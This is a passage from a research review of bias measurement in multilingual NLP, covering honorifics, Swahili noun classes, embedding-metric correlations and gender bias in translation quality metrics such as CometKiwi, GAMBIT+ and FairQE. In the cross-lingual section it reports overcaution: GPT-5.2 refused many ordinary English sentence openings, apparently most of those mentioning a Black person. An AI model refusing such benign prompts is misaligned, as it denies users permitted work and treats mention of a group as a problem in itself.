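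The polite ending made little difference for Google, which used feminine words in 10.6% of the sentences without it and 9.6% of those with it. Kakao's figures were also almost unchanged. Papago's fell from 15.1% to 8.1%, but its published figures are inconsistent. They imply an overall feminine share of 9.7%, 11.6% or 5.0% for the same 4,236 sentences, depending on whether the sentences are grouped by formality, politeness or content. None of these discrepancies is large enough to explain the gap between *kyay* and *ku salam*.

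To compare the systems, Cho and colleagues calculated a score for each group of sentences:

*P* = √(*p*ᵂ × *p*ᴹ + *p*ᴺ)

Here *p*ᵂ, *p*ᴹ and *p*ᴺ are the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations. A system that is always neutral scores 1, one that splits evenly between "he" and "she" scores 0.5, and one that always uses the same gender scores 0. A system can raise its score by using "she" for hairdressers and "he" for engineers, as Google did to some extent. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at the translations as well as the score.

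Newer tests of honorifics mostly ask whether a model can control them at all. In *LoCar* (2026), Jeong, Park and colleagues tested Korean in-car assistants, which must keep to the speech level the manufacturer chose. The reference standard is unusually simple because there is no relationship to infer, but the models still often failed to maintain the required level.

Language models judging whether an answer used the right speech level agreed with people only 69% of the time, mainly because they confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. Jeong and colleagues added a simple check of the verb endings, which raised agreement to 94%. For answers meant to be in *hapsyo*, the check raised GPT-5 mini's agreement with people by 52 percentage points, so without it the model could have agreed with them at most 48% of the time.

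Existing Japanese text is hard to use for such tests because it rarely states the social relationship between speakers. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (2023) gives the example of a boss who asks a junior worker whether there are any snacks left. The Japanese sentence mentions neither person, so a model given only the sentence couldn't determine who ranked higher. The researchers therefore wrote templates that let them specify the relationship.

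Javanese again breaks the assumption that two versions of a sentence differ in only one word. In a sentence about a woman named Srini eating from a folded leaf, "eats" is *mangan* in the casual Ngoko style, *nedha* in the formal Krama style and *dhahar* in the refined versions of both. The word for the leaf's use as a plate also changes, from *ajange* in Ngoko to *ambengipun* in refined Krama. A difference in probability between the Ngoko and refined Krama sentences could therefore come from either word.

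Farhansyah and colleagues collected 4,024 sentences in these four styles and used them to test models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had to identify a sentence's style, convert it to another style, and translate to and from Indonesian. The models also wrote conversations for 160 pairs of speakers with different social roles. They struggled with most of the styles and favoured some over others.

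*LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in 20 Indonesian languages, found that every model handled casual Javanese better than formal Javanese on every task. This is probably because people write casual Javanese more often. Results for Sundanese and Madurese, whose speakers use formal styles more in daily life, showed no consistent pattern. If some groups of Javanese speakers write more formally than others, they will get worse results for a reason unrelated to what they ask.

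Poor control of honorifics is a social bias only if it differs between groups, such as female and male teachers of the same age.

### What Swahili noun classes show about people

Noun classes are different again, because a noun's class usually determines the agreement and the speaker has no relationship to judge. Palmieri and Kogkalidis (2024), in *Nominal Class Assignment in Swahili*, use three sentences with the same verb:

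| English | Swahili | Prefix on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| The child has fallen | *Mtoto ameanguka* | *a-* |
| The tree has fallen | *Mti umeanguka* | *u-* |
| The book has fallen | *Kitabu kimeanguka* | *ki-* |

Linguists traditionally count 18 noun classes, including some that standard Swahili lacks. Most form pairs, with one class for the singular and one for the plural. Since agreement doesn't reveal a person's gender, Swahili works much like a genderless language in a test of gender bias.

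Noun classes could matter for other kinds of bias if they carry social meaning, but linguists disagree about how much they carry. Some consider the classes arbitrary, while others link each to ideas such as plants, people or small objects. Palmieri and Kogkalidis studied this by training a small language model to predict a noun's class from its English dictionary definition. They avoided Swahili embeddings because the verbs around a noun mark its class, just as Spanish articles mark a noun's gender.

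The model predicted the *a-*/*wa-* class, which covers people and other living things, with an F1 score of 89 out of 100, but scored only 30 on *ki-*/*vi-*, the class of "book". Its average across nine groups was 34.5, compared with 14.3 for random guesses that accounted for class frequency. Meaning therefore helps predict a noun's class, but it helps much more for people than for objects such as books and baskets.

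Several traditional Swahili words for disabled people begin with *ki-*, a prefix of the *ki-*/*vi-* noun class, including *kipofu*, "blind person", and *kiziwi*, "deaf person". The prefix alone is weak evidence that a speaker is demeaning anyone, although a word can still offend for other reasons. Linguists associate this class with small objects and diminutives, so one interpretation is that the prefix presents disabled people as lesser or as things. But *kiongozi*, "leader", and *kijana*, "young person", have the same prefix, and in standard Swahili all four words take the agreement for people, so "the blind person has arrived" is *kipofu amefika* and not *kipofu kimefika*.

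### Comparing English and Swahili prompts

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested newer models than most of the studies above, but it didn't test noun class. The researchers combined 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A … is known for", with the names of social groups and translated them into Swahili with Google Translate. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 4,900 prompts in each language on nine subjects, including gender, race and disability. The published Swahili templates use the agreement for people throughout, as in *anajulikana kwa* ("is known for"), so the study can't show whether a different agreement would change the results.

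Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each completion contained a stereotype. The overall rates were nearly the same in both languages. GPT-5.2's was 43.4% in English and 44.8% in Swahili, and Gemini's was 37.9% in English and 38.0% in Swahili. The content sometimes differed. For a prompt about what people would think if a woman was successful, Gemini answered in English that she was "bossy or difficult" and in Swahili that perhaps she had been lucky or had help. Among Gemini's stereotyped completions, 19.8% had a neutral tone in English and 40.1% in Swahili, mostly because fewer of the Swahili ones were positive.

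GPT-5.2's stereotype rate differed most on race and ethnicity, rising from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. Refusals may explain much of this rise. GPT-5.2 refused 169 English prompts, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, but no Swahili ones. The published statistics imply about 600 prompts on that subject in each language. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, the rate among the English prompts that GPT-5.2 completed was about 47%, and the rise in Swahili was about 4 percentage points instead of 12. But Gemini refused no prompts, and its rate on the same subject still rose by 8.3 points, so refusals may not explain everything.

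The refusals seem to have affected some groups far more than the paper suggests. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but each group appeared in 50 templates, so its rate has to be a multiple of 2%. The figure does match 30 as a share of all 169 refusals, which would mean that GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English prompts about a Black person, or 60%. These prompts were ordinary sentence openings, and refusing them treats mention of the group as a problem in itself.

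Zhang and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the English and Swahili completions had similar meanings. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison within one language, since rewording an English prompt might also change the answers. Native speakers found many errors in the Swahili prompts, including an invented word for "Sikh". Zhang and colleagues argue that awkward, English-like translations would make the two languages look more alike. That may be true of the phrasing, but a mistranslated group name could make the answers differ more.

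A test of noun class would have to vary the agreement while keeping the noun and the meaning the same. The following pair is an illustration, not an item from a published test:

- *Kipofu amefika*: "The blind person has arrived", with the agreement for people.
- *Kipofu kimefika*: the same sentence, with the agreement for things.

Standard Swahili requires the first version, so a much higher probability for it would show only that the model had learned the grammar. The researcher would need to compare the result with the same pair for *kiongozi*, "leader". Suppose the version with *ki-* received 2% of the pair's probability for the leader and 10% for the blind person. The model would then be more likely to use the grammar of things for a blind person, even though the correct form was more probable for both. A rare noun might produce the same gap, so the test would need many words for disabled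 people and about equally common *ki-* nouns for other people.

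## Whether the measures agree, and biases in automatic scoring

Testing a model's embeddings is usually quicker than collecting and checking thousands of its translations, so developers would like to use the embedding test to predict how biased the translations will be. This works only if the models that look most biased on one measure also look most biased on the other. Researchers check this by scoring many models on both measures and calculating the correlation.

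### Do embedding scores predict behaviour?

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compares WEAT, the association test for word embeddings, with the behaviour of programs built on the same embeddings. The researchers used WinoBias to test an English program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. They also tested programs that detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and counted a program as biased if it performed better on tweets aimed at one group than on those aimed at another.

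The researchers varied the level of bias in the embeddings either by removing some stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or farther apart after training.

For English pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with behaviour when the embeddings came from word2vec, but none when they came from fastText. For English hate speech, the two measures had no overall relationship. In Spanish, no condition produced a positive correlation for gender, and one produced a moderate negative correlation.

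Spanish also needed a new word list because, in an earlier, literal translation of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were feminine, including *ciencia* ("science") and *novela* ("novel"). Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used pairs such as *científico* and *científica* ("scientific") so that grammatical gender would cancel out. The balance is imperfect because *física* and *química* are also the names of physics and chemistry. They left the pronoun test out of the Spanish experiments because gender agreement would have revealed the answers.

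The Spanish result is weak evidence that embeddings can't predict behaviour. The researchers had fewer data points than in English and found it harder to produce a wide range of bias. Their gender test also measured associations with science and art, while the program's task was to detect abuse. A model could associate men with science and still detect abuse of women and men equally well.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) tested whether this kind of mismatch explained the missing correlations in English. They replaced WEAT's standard words with words from the behavioural tests, such as the jobs in WinoBias. The table gives the range of rank correlations across two types of embedding and several ways of scoring behaviour.

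| Behaviour compared with WEAT | Standard word lists | Words from the behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Linking pronouns to jobs (WinoBias) | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Detecting hate speech aimed at men or women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

Matching the words made a large difference for pronouns but little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so associations between single words can't capture what the program does.

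The pronoun result is harder to interpret because the researchers also used the matched words to alter the embeddings. Moving "nurse" closer to "she" would then affect both measures directly. For the standard lists, they altered words related to careers, maths and the arts, which may have left the embeddings of the WinoBias jobs almost unchanged. The high correlations therefore show that deliberately changing an embedding can affect the program's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that WEAT could rank models from different developers. Even when WEAT was zero, the program's F1 scores on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences differed by about 0.1.

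Results for language models are also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) compared eight measures on five BERT-type models and found correlations from −0.80 to 0.94. If each measure gives one score per model, a correlation must be above about 0.88 or below about −0.88 to be statistically significant, so most of these figures could be due to chance. The −0.80 was between a measure of a model's internals and BiasInBios, which tests whether a program recognises people's professions from their biographies equally well for women and men. Delobelle and colleagues expected negative correlations with BiasInBios because its score rises with bias, but most of the other measures' scores do too, so a negative correlation would normally mean that the two measures rank the models in opposite orders.

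A larger comparison, *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), covers 19 language models. Its intrinsic and extrinsic measures did not necessarily correlate either, even after the researchers corrected for mismatched definitions and noisy test data. Katô and Miyao point out that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so the models may have been too similar for a correlation to show.

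### Noise and differences of definition

Two measures can disagree because at least one of them is unreliable. Delobelle and colleagues tested reliability by changing only the sentence around the test word, with the same model and measure. They used sentences that should add almost no meaning, such as "This is the …" and "The … is here", and scored 20 random selections of jobs with each. When they used BERT's embedding of the whole sentence, the correlations between scores from different sentences ranged from −0.57 to 0.78. The embedding of the test word alone gave more consistent results, with correlations of up to 0.97.

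This kind of noise limits how well any two measures can agree. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself on new sentences, the highest correlation to expect between the two measures is

√(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

With values of 0.5 and 0.8, the limit is about 0.63, even if both measures are designed to detect exactly the same thing.

Measures can also disagree because they define bias differently. Delobelle and colleagues give an example from Dutch. An earlier evaluation of RobBERT, a Dutch language model, treated associations between pronouns and jobs as normal and counted a general preference for masculine pronouns as the bias. The log-probability score that Bartl and colleagues applied to German does the opposite, because it removes the general preference and measures the associations that remain. Two imaginary models show the effect:

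| Model | "He" for engineers | "He" for nurses | Average preference for "he" | Difference between the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| B | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |

Model A is more biased by the first definition and model B by the second. More test sentences would only make both results more certain. The two definitions also ranked commercial translation systems differently on WinoMT in 2019.

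Researchers can sometimes predict such disagreements. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) expresses many fairness measures as versions of three general formulas, and finds that their results differ because of the settings chosen for each. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that a model's associations and the fairness of its results can be completely independent, so researchers shouldn't expect the two to correlate. They also found no correlation across the most widely used language models of the time.

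When two measures disagree, a researcher can repeat each one on new sentences to tell whether the cause is noise or different definitions of bias. If either measure gives inconsistent results, noise is at least part of the problem. If both give consistent results but still disagree, they probably detect different things.

Two translation studies described earlier provide some evidence on whether measures agree in languages with grammatical gender. The surprisal score of Staliūnaitė and colleagues tracked gender accuracy on WinoMT but not on mGeNTE, and BLEU barely predicted the correction work that Savoldi and colleagues measured. In both studies, agreement depended on what the second measure counted as a mistake or as correction work.

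### Programs that score translations

Unlike BLEU, a quality estimation metric needs only the source text and the translation, so developers can use it on millions of sentences that nobody has translated by hand. Some of these metrics, such as CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Others are scores that a general language model gives when prompted.

If such a metric gives higher scores to translations in one gender, it can distort other measures of bias, such as EuroGEST, which uses COMET to filter its translations.

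Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 quality estimation metrics on translations from English into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Russian. Professional translators had written a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence that differed only in the words that mark gender. When the English leaves the gender open, a metric with no preference should have a ratio of feminine to masculine scores of 1.

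Most metrics gave the masculine version a significantly higher score in most languages. The clearest exception was MetricX, whose two versions showed no significant difference in German. The preference was stronger in the larger versions of CometKiwi, and it grew with size among three open language models used with prompts. Size may not be the cause, because the three language models came from different developers and the CometKiwi versions from different years.

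The figures in *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) support the pattern for CometKiwi but not for MetricX. In French, the ratio was 0.978 for CometKiwi 22 and 0.903 for the larger CometKiwi 23 XL. The two sizes of MetricX 24 scored about the same in French, Spanish and Italian, and the larger one was closer to 1 in Arabic, German and Hindi.

A metric that scores the masculine version of an ambiguous sentence higher is consistent with the generic masculine standard. Sentences that state the person's gender avoid this dispute because only one version is correct. Zaranis and colleagues counted an error whenever a metric did not score the correct version higher. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the eight languages.

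| Metric | Errors | Error rate for women divided by error rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 |

Most metrics made more errors about women than about men, which is bias under any of the standards that require a translation to keep a stated gender. CometKiwi 23 XXL was the exception. It had the strongest masculine preference of the three CometKiwi versions on ambiguous sentences, but it made the fewest errors on sentences where the gender was clear, and slightly more of those errors were about men. A metric's preference on ambiguous sentences is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on clear ones.

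Mistral 7B looked almost perfectly fair on ambiguous sentences, with an average ratio of 0.996, because it often failed to distinguish the two versions. In another test, where the previous sentence revealed the gender, it gave both versions the same score 85% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. These models tend to give round scores such as 85, 90 or 95, which hide small differences.

Adding the previous sentence caused a different problem for the neural metrics. CometKiwi 22 made errors in 28% of cases when given that sentence only in English. When the researchers also supplied a machine translation of it, the error rate fell to 19%, but the ratio of women's errors to men's rose from 0.84 to 6.68. If the cases were split equally between women and men, the error rate would have fallen from about 30% to 5% for men and risen from about 26% to 33% for women. The translated sentence may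 have contained masculine forms, so part of this bias could come from the translation system.

Zaranis and colleagues also compared neutral and gendered translations in Italian, Spanish and German, using ambiguous sentences from mGeNTE. All the metrics except MetricX and Mistral 7B scored the gendered version significantly higher. This is weaker evidence of bias than the comparison of masculine and feminine translations, because neutral rewording changes more of the sentence. Some of mGeNTE's neutral versions also change the meaning, which a good metric should penalize. Even so, a system that translates neutrally would look worse to a developer who relies on these metrics.

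### From scores to training data

Developers often train translation systems on text from the web and discard sentence pairs that score below a threshold. Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical threshold of 0.8 to CometKiwi 23 XXL's scores for ambiguous sentences translated into Italian. This filter kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones. A small difference in average scores can have a large effect on how many translations are kept if many of them score close to the threshold.

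If 20% of the gendered sentences in a collection were feminine, filtering at these rates would reduce their share to about 17%. A system trained on the remaining sentences might use masculine forms more often, and its translations could later become part of another system's training data. Zaranis and colleagues didn't train a system on the filtered text, so this cycle is plausible but undemonstrated.

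A metric can also influence translations directly through quality-aware decoding, in which a system produces many candidate translations and the metric chooses the best one. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct produce 50 candidates for each ambiguous sentence in six languages. They counted how often the chosen translation matched words found only in the feminine reference or only in the masculine one, and reported the difference, with negative numbers meaning more masculine matches. The difference was −45.7 with ordinary decoding, −46.8 when CometKiwi 22 chose the translation, and −43.5 when CometKiwi 23 XXL did.

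The paper describes this as evidence that a more biased metric widens the gap. But CometKiwi 23 XXL, which narrowed the gap, had the stronger masculine preference on ambiguous sentences. Both changes are also small compared with TowerInstruct's existing masculine default. Some of the change could come from sampling the 50 candidates randomly, since ordinary decoding always takes the most probable next token. A random choice from the same 50 candidates would have been a better baseline.

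Developers also use these scores to compare finished systems. A metric that scores masculine forms higher can make a system that uses them look better, even if its translations are otherwise no more accurate.

### GAMBIT+ and the Icelandic problem

*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 33 language pairs by combining three source languages (English, Finnish and Turkish) with 11 target languages that have grammatical gender. Each pair has 8,771 short texts about people in particular occupations, each with a masculine and a feminine translation by Claude Sonnet 3.5. The organisers of a 2025 competition for translation metrics ran the test, which produced usable results for ten metrics.

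All ten metrics gave significantly different scores to the two versions in every language. The main figures show only the size of the difference, not which gender scored higher. Filandrianos and colleagues divided each difference by the metric's range, the distance between its highest and lowest scores. For UvA-MT, the average difference was 104% of the range, which is impossible because no two scores can be farther apart than the highest and lowest. The published ranges are very narrow, so they may cover averages instead of individual scores, which would make all the percentages too high.

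UvA-MT probably also explains why the differences looked larger for English sources than for Finnish or Turkish ones. It was the only metric tested solely on English sources, and including it raises the average of the metrics' overall figures by about 9 points, from 13.2% to 22.3%. In seven target languages, the figures for English sources were higher than those for Finnish by a similar amount, 8.5 to 9.6 points. In the other four, the two were within a point of each other, perhaps because UvA-MT behaved differently there. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that English has more gender marking, which might strengthen associations between jobs and gender.

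The results for individual occupations did show a direction. Almost every occupation leaned masculine or was close to even, since the tenth most feminine-leaning job averaged only −0.8%. The most masculine-leaning jobs included ships' engineers, plumbers and people who set off explosives, while the most feminine-leaning included fashion models, childcare workers and midwives. Every metric scored the masculine version higher for each of the ten most masculine-leaning jobs, and three of the ten metrics did so even for the most feminine-leaning job.

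This looks like a masculine default combined with a stereotype, but word frequency may also contribute. In many languages, the feminine form of "plumber" is rarer than the feminine form of "midwife", and a metric may score rare words lower whatever they mean. With every metric, the score gap between the two versions of a text also tended to be larger when more words differed, although most of these correlations were weak, at about 0.2 or less.

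Icelandic was among the three languages with the largest differences, alongside Arabic and Russian. Ingimundarson and colleagues also found invented feminine forms in these pairs. They cite a count of Icelandic occupation terms, which suggests that most jobs have no feminine noun for a translator to use. Some jobs do have one, such as the director of an institute, who can be called *forstöðumaður* or *forstöðukona*. A writer can also keep the masculine noun and use feminine agreement to show that the person is a woman. Some of the texts do this, although Filandrianos and colleagues intended the noun's gender to change.

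A good metric should give an invented word a low score, so the Icelandic results can't be used as evidence of gender bias. The automatic check of the translations could easily have missed this problem, because it used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to judge whether the two versions differed only in the gender of the occupation, not whether both words existed. Filandrianos and colleagues looked at about 100 pairs that the check had rejected and concluded that it was too strict. They don't report having speakers of each language review the pairs it accepted.

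The overall masculine preference remains when Icelandic is excluded. With Finnish sources, which avoid the UvA-MT problem, removing Icelandic lowers the average difference across target languages from 13.1% to 12.7%. For Arabic, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Russian, the earlier study by Zaranis and colleagues found the same preference in translations by professionals. The evidence is less secure for Czech, Greek, Serbian and Ukrainian, which that study didn't cover. Between 91% and 96% of the pairs in these four languages passed the automatic check, but native speakers would need to confirm that people use the feminine forms.

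### FairQE

Jang and colleagues designed FairQE to correct an existing metric without retraining it. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, looks for words in the source that indicate a person's gender or leave it open. It then writes alternative translations that can be masculine, feminine or neutral. The existing metric scores the original translation and the alternatives, and GPT-4.1 mini also scores the original after comparing it with the alternatives.

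The system combines the two scores, giving GPT-4.1 mini more weight when the metric seems biased. For an ambiguous sentence, *b* is the gap between the metric's highest and lowest scores for the different versions. The weight is

*w* = 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*)

and the final score is

*w* × (language model's score) + (1 − *w*) × (metric's score)

Suppose the metric gives the masculine version 0.84 and the feminine version 0.80, and there is no neutral version. Then *b* is 0.04 and *w* is about 0.17. If GPT-4.1 mini gives both versions 0.90, the final scores are 0.85 and about 0.82. The gap shrinks by only a sixth, because the metric still determines most of the score. For sentences that state the gender, *b* instead measures how much higher the metric scores a version with the wrong gender than the correct one.

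The table shows the ratio of feminine to masculine scores when Jang and colleagues applied FairQE to CometKiwi 22.

| Target language | CometKiwi 22 alone | With FairQE |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.983 | 0.995 |
| French | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Italian | 0.979 | 0.992 |
| Arabic | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| German | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Hindi | 0.991 | 0.997 |

The average ratio rose from 0.985 to 0.994, which removes more than half of the masculine preference. This is surprising because GPT-4.1 mini's scores alone had an average ratio of 0.983, slightly worse than CometKiwi's, and mixing the two in fixed proportions should give a result between them. FairQE can do better if it relies on GPT-4.1 mini mainly for sentences where CometKiwi is biased and GPT-4.1 mini is not. The result also depends on the number 5 in the formula. Jang and colleagues found that larger values could push the ratio above 1, favouring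 the feminine, and make the scores less stable.

FairQE could reach a ratio of 1, meaning no preference, simply by giving all the different versions it produces the average of their CometKiwi scores. A better test is whether the system recognises the correct gender when the source states it. On this test, FairQE raised CometKiwi's accuracy from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi, from 95.0% to 97.3% in Arabic and from 99.2% to 99.7% in German. MetricX 24 XL reached 78.9% in Hindi without any correction, so switching to that metric would have helped more in Hindi.

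FairQE helped neutral translations less. With CometKiwi, the ratio of neutral to gendered scores rose from 0.974 to 0.980 in German and hardly changed in Spanish. With MetricX, the ratio reached 0.995 in Spanish, but neutral versions still scored lower than gendered ones in all three languages tested.

Jang and colleagues tested general quality only for translation from English into German, where the correction did not make the scores less accurate overall. It raised CometKiwi's agreement with human ratings, on a combined measure, from 0.743 to 0.812. A prompt-based metric, GEMBA-MQM, reached 0.830 but had a stronger masculine preference. FairQE needs several calls to a language model for many sentences, which would be expensive when filtering millions of sentences for training.
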